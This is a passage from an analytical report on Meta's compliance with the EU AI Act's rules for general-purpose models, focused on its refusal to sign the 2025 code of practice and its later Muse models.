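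*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned 2025 industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, shared the Commission's view of the licence. It said that standard licences such as Apache and MIT meet the Act's definition and that Llama 4's does not. It also called the 10^25 threshold too blunt and recommended that the Commission raise it to 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open text model, would then no longer have been presumed to pose systemic risk, and the licence dispute would have mattered for that model too. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

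### What Meta's 2026 models change

Meta has since moved away from open-source models. Muse Spark, released in 2026, is proprietary, so the exemption does not apply to it, and Meta cannot object to duties on that model by citing the special position of open-source developers.

In August 2026 Meta also released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters for running AI agents on a user's own machine. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that it is small enough for a Mac or a PC with one consumer graphics chip, and that Meta published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Meta can fairly call this model open source, because the licence has no user threshold or territorial exclusion, and a European start-up can build on Glimmer on the same terms as an American one.

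Glimmer is probably below the systemic-risk line as well. If it is a dense model, it would need about 55 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations under the Commission's formula, and the most heavily trained of the Commission's small example models used 36 trillion. Of the duties in the table, only the copyright policy and the training summary would then apply to Meta for Glimmer.

This combination of a closed model and a small, properly open one fits the Act much better than Llama did, though nothing suggests that the Act brought it about. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that when Meta released Glimmer, Zuckerberg called for lower barriers to open models in the United States to help them compete with Chinese ones, and Meta said it would launch more open-weight models soon. If training one of those takes more than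 10^25 operations, Meta will again have to meet the full set of duties for a model it gives away, this time without the grace period that Llama 3.1 has.

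## Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice

The AI Act states the duties of model providers in broad terms, and the code of practice supplies the detail. Article 53 of the Act, for example, requires a copyright policy but specifies little about its contents. According to Marcelin and Apraxine's research note for the European Parliament, *The European Union's AI code of practice* (2025), independent experts began drafting the code in July 2024, with nearly 1,400 participants in the first round, and missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission published the fourth and final version on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

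### What signatories promise

The code has 40 measures in three chapters. In the transparency chapter, signatories promise to document each model, keep the documentation up to date, and give relevant parts of it to companies that build on the model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a standard form for the documentation. These measures don't apply to models that qualify for the Act's open-source exemption.

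The copyright chapter has five measures. One requires a signatory's crawlers, which collect web pages for training, to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. Another requires safeguards against a model reproducing protected works from its training data.

The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. They must write a framework that defines risk tiers and the safeguards each requires, and they must confirm it at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. They then test the model, decide whether its risks are acceptable, and explain their reasoning in a "Model Report" for the AI Office.

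In return, the European Commission promised to focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and to treat those that could not implement everything at once as acting in good faith, according to its *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. But following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, according to the code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

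### From criticism to refusal

Kaplan called the draft code unworkable at an event Meta held in Brussels on 4 February 2025, when the experts writing it still had two drafts to produce. He also complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", as Stieffatre (2025) reported in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*.

Ania Helseth, a Meta policy manager in Brussels, was more cautious when she spoke that spring or early summer on *HL Influencers*, a podcast from the law firm Hogan Lovells. She said she could not give Meta's position until the final draft appeared, but she wanted the EU to pause the Act's implementation. She objected that many groups had a say in the code although only AI companies would have to comply with it. She also said it was hard to launch products "when you don't really know what rules apply to you", much the same complaint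 Sherman had made in 2024.

In early July, the heads of 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Siemens and BNP, also asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) attributes the request to worries about the Act's complexity and its effect on competitiveness. The Commission replied that the legal deadlines would stand.

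On 18 July Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. He objected that the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He cited the 44 companies in support, though in their letter the companies asked for a delay to the law and did not advise anyone against signing.

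Kaplan made the announcement. Sherman has made no known public comment on the code, so it would be wrong to attribute these two grounds to him.

### Did the code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan did not say in his statement which measures he meant. The table compares the Act with the parts of the code that developers disputed or that most affect open models.

| Subject | The Act | The code |
|---|---|---|
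| Web crawling | A policy to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs | Crawlers obey robots.txt and other "appropriate" machine-readable opt-outs |
| Copying in outputs | A policy to comply with EU copyright law, with no specific mention of outputs | Technical safeguards against infringing copies |
| Safety reporting | Documentation if the AI Office asks, plus reports of serious incidents | A Model Report written before release, whether or not the AI Office asks |
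| Risk management | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Risk tiers, forecasts of when future models will exceed them, assigned responsibilities, a "healthy risk culture" |
| Security | Protect the model and its hardware | The same, until the provider publishes the weights |

The crawling measure mostly spells out an existing duty. The Act already requires providers to respect opt-outs, and robots.txt is a common way to express one. The word "appropriate" still leaves room for argument, since a researcher mentioned by Marcelin and Apraxine listed six other available standards.

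The measure on outputs better supports Kaplan's complaint. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, similarly called the code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The measure is also harder to meet with an open model. A company that runs a closed model can filter answers on its own servers, but Meta would have to build the safeguard into a model that other people can alter.

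Still, it would be strange for a policy on complying with copyright law to ignore copied outputs. Even Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank that found the third draft too restrictive on copyright, agreed that models should not reproduce protected works directly. The drafters also softened their text. Communia (2025), a group that campaigns for the public domain, notes that the final version no longer has a measure aimed at "memorisation", the storage of training passages inside the model. The remaining safeguards need only be "appropriate and proportionate".

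The safety chapter adds the most to the Act's wording. Article 55 doesn't mention forecasts or a risk culture, and the Act doesn't require a full safety report before every release. Kaplan was literally correct on these points. His phrase "far beyond" is harder to justify, because a company can hardly assess and reduce a risk without making someone responsible for it and deciding how much risk is too much.

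Article 56 of the Act requires the code to cover "at least" the duties for general-purpose models, which leaves the drafters some room to add to them. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. This doesn't answer Kaplan's complaint that the code demands too much. The Commission's better answer to him is that the code is voluntary.

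### Did it create legal uncertainty?

Some of the code is unclear. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code's publication, the European Commission's own technology department issued a study of how to interpret just one commitment, on responsibility for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on the measure where "the need for clarification is greatest" and gives providers a checklist.

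The safety chapter's drafters were also unhappy with the scope of the AI Act. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test. Their concern was with the Act, however, which applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code.

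For the same reason, uncertainty is a weak reason for refusing to sign. Without the code, a provider has to work from Articles 53 and 55 alone, which are vaguer on almost every row of the table. Meta may have preferred this, because broad duties let a company choose its own interpretation and defend it in court, whereas a signatory has made detailed promises that the AI Office will check. Wanting that discretion is a rational reason not to sign, but it is nearly the opposite of wanting the clarity Sherman had asked for.

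Signing would not have committed Meta for long. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and if the code changes, the Commission will invite them to sign the new version.

Kaplan's February complaint about open-source models also does not fit the final text well. As the security row shows, the code removes one of the Act's awkward demands on open models. The duty to protect a model's weights ends when they are published, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

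### The companies that signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

The French developer Mistral is the most useful comparison because it also releases open-weight models. It had asked for a two-year delay to the Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, but it still signed the code. Releasing open weights therefore did not rule out signing, though Mistral has no social networks to draw training data from and may have had less to explain.

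Google signed, but said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it remained concerned that the Act and the code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". The signatures are therefore poor evidence that companies liked the code. Bertuzzi reported that the US government had accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign, and a company that expects years of supervision has an obvious reason to start on good terms with its regulator.

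xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta could have done something similar. If copyright was the problem, it could have signed the safety chapter, and if the safety chapter went too far, it could have signed the other two. Its refusal of all three suggests that its objection was to the whole exercise, or that it wanted to make a political point.

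Meta is the main Western holdout, but two large Chinese developers, DeepSeek and ByteDance, are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

### What Meta still has to do

Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the code, and the deadlines remain August 2025 for new models and August 2027 for older ones.

The Commission expects a provider that has not signed to report its compliance measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. It suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the provider's measures with the code's. For web crawling, for example, Meta would describe which opt-outs its crawlers obey, identify any that the code covers but Meta ignores, and explain why its policy still satisfies Article 53. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows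 less about how they work.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers, demand information, test models, order providers to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall models. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which for Meta means several billion euros. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, describes informal technical talks with providers as the first choice, with these powers in reserve.

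Draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

### How Meta has complied since

Meta released Muse Spark, its proprietary model, in the EU on 8 April 2026, the same month as its general launch, without having signed the code. The model is the first real test of Meta's refusal to sign because it has no grace period.

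It is probably a systemic-risk model. Meta reports more than 10 trillion training tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio. If Meta trained on all of that data once, a dense model would cross the threshold under the Commission's formula at about 56 billion parameters, which is a modest size for a company's flagship model.

The token figures come from Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the Act requires. The summary confirms that Meta trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with its AI, but its other answers give little detail. When asked which websites its crawlers visited most, Meta refers readers to a general page for web developers. Just after answering "No" when asked whether it has signed the code, Meta gives the same link to explain how it respects copyright opt-outs, so a newspaper would learn almost nothing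 about whether Meta honoured its opt-out.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades companies' public summaries of training content using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. These grades are researchers' assessments, not legal findings. Signing the code doesn't guarantee better grades, since the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives Microsoft, a signatory, a D and an F for its Phi-4 model. Meta may also have given the AI Office more information privately.

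Meta published a report on Muse Spark's chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks. According to PulseAugur's *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment*, an AI-generated digest, initial tests indicated high chemical and biological risks, and Meta added safeguards before release. The code's safety chapter calls for this kind of work, so Meta can't have been objecting to testing itself.

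The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies, after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Meta was very likely one of the recipients, though the Commission's spokesman described a general exercise, not a case against any one company. In December, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were written on the assumption that a company has either signed the code or met its three chapters another way.

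As of early December 2026, no fine or formal proceeding against Meta under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models is publicly known. The Commission has ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp, but that is a competition case.

The EU eventually postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, through a 2026 amendment called the AI Omnibus, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule.

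Meta has also become more selective in its opposition. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reported in August that Meta had accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Meta may still have reason to want the terms of the older code of practice. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and had not decided about version 1.3. A signatory could stop protecting those weights as soon as it published them, but Meta, which has not signed, will have to persuade the AI Office that it may do the same.
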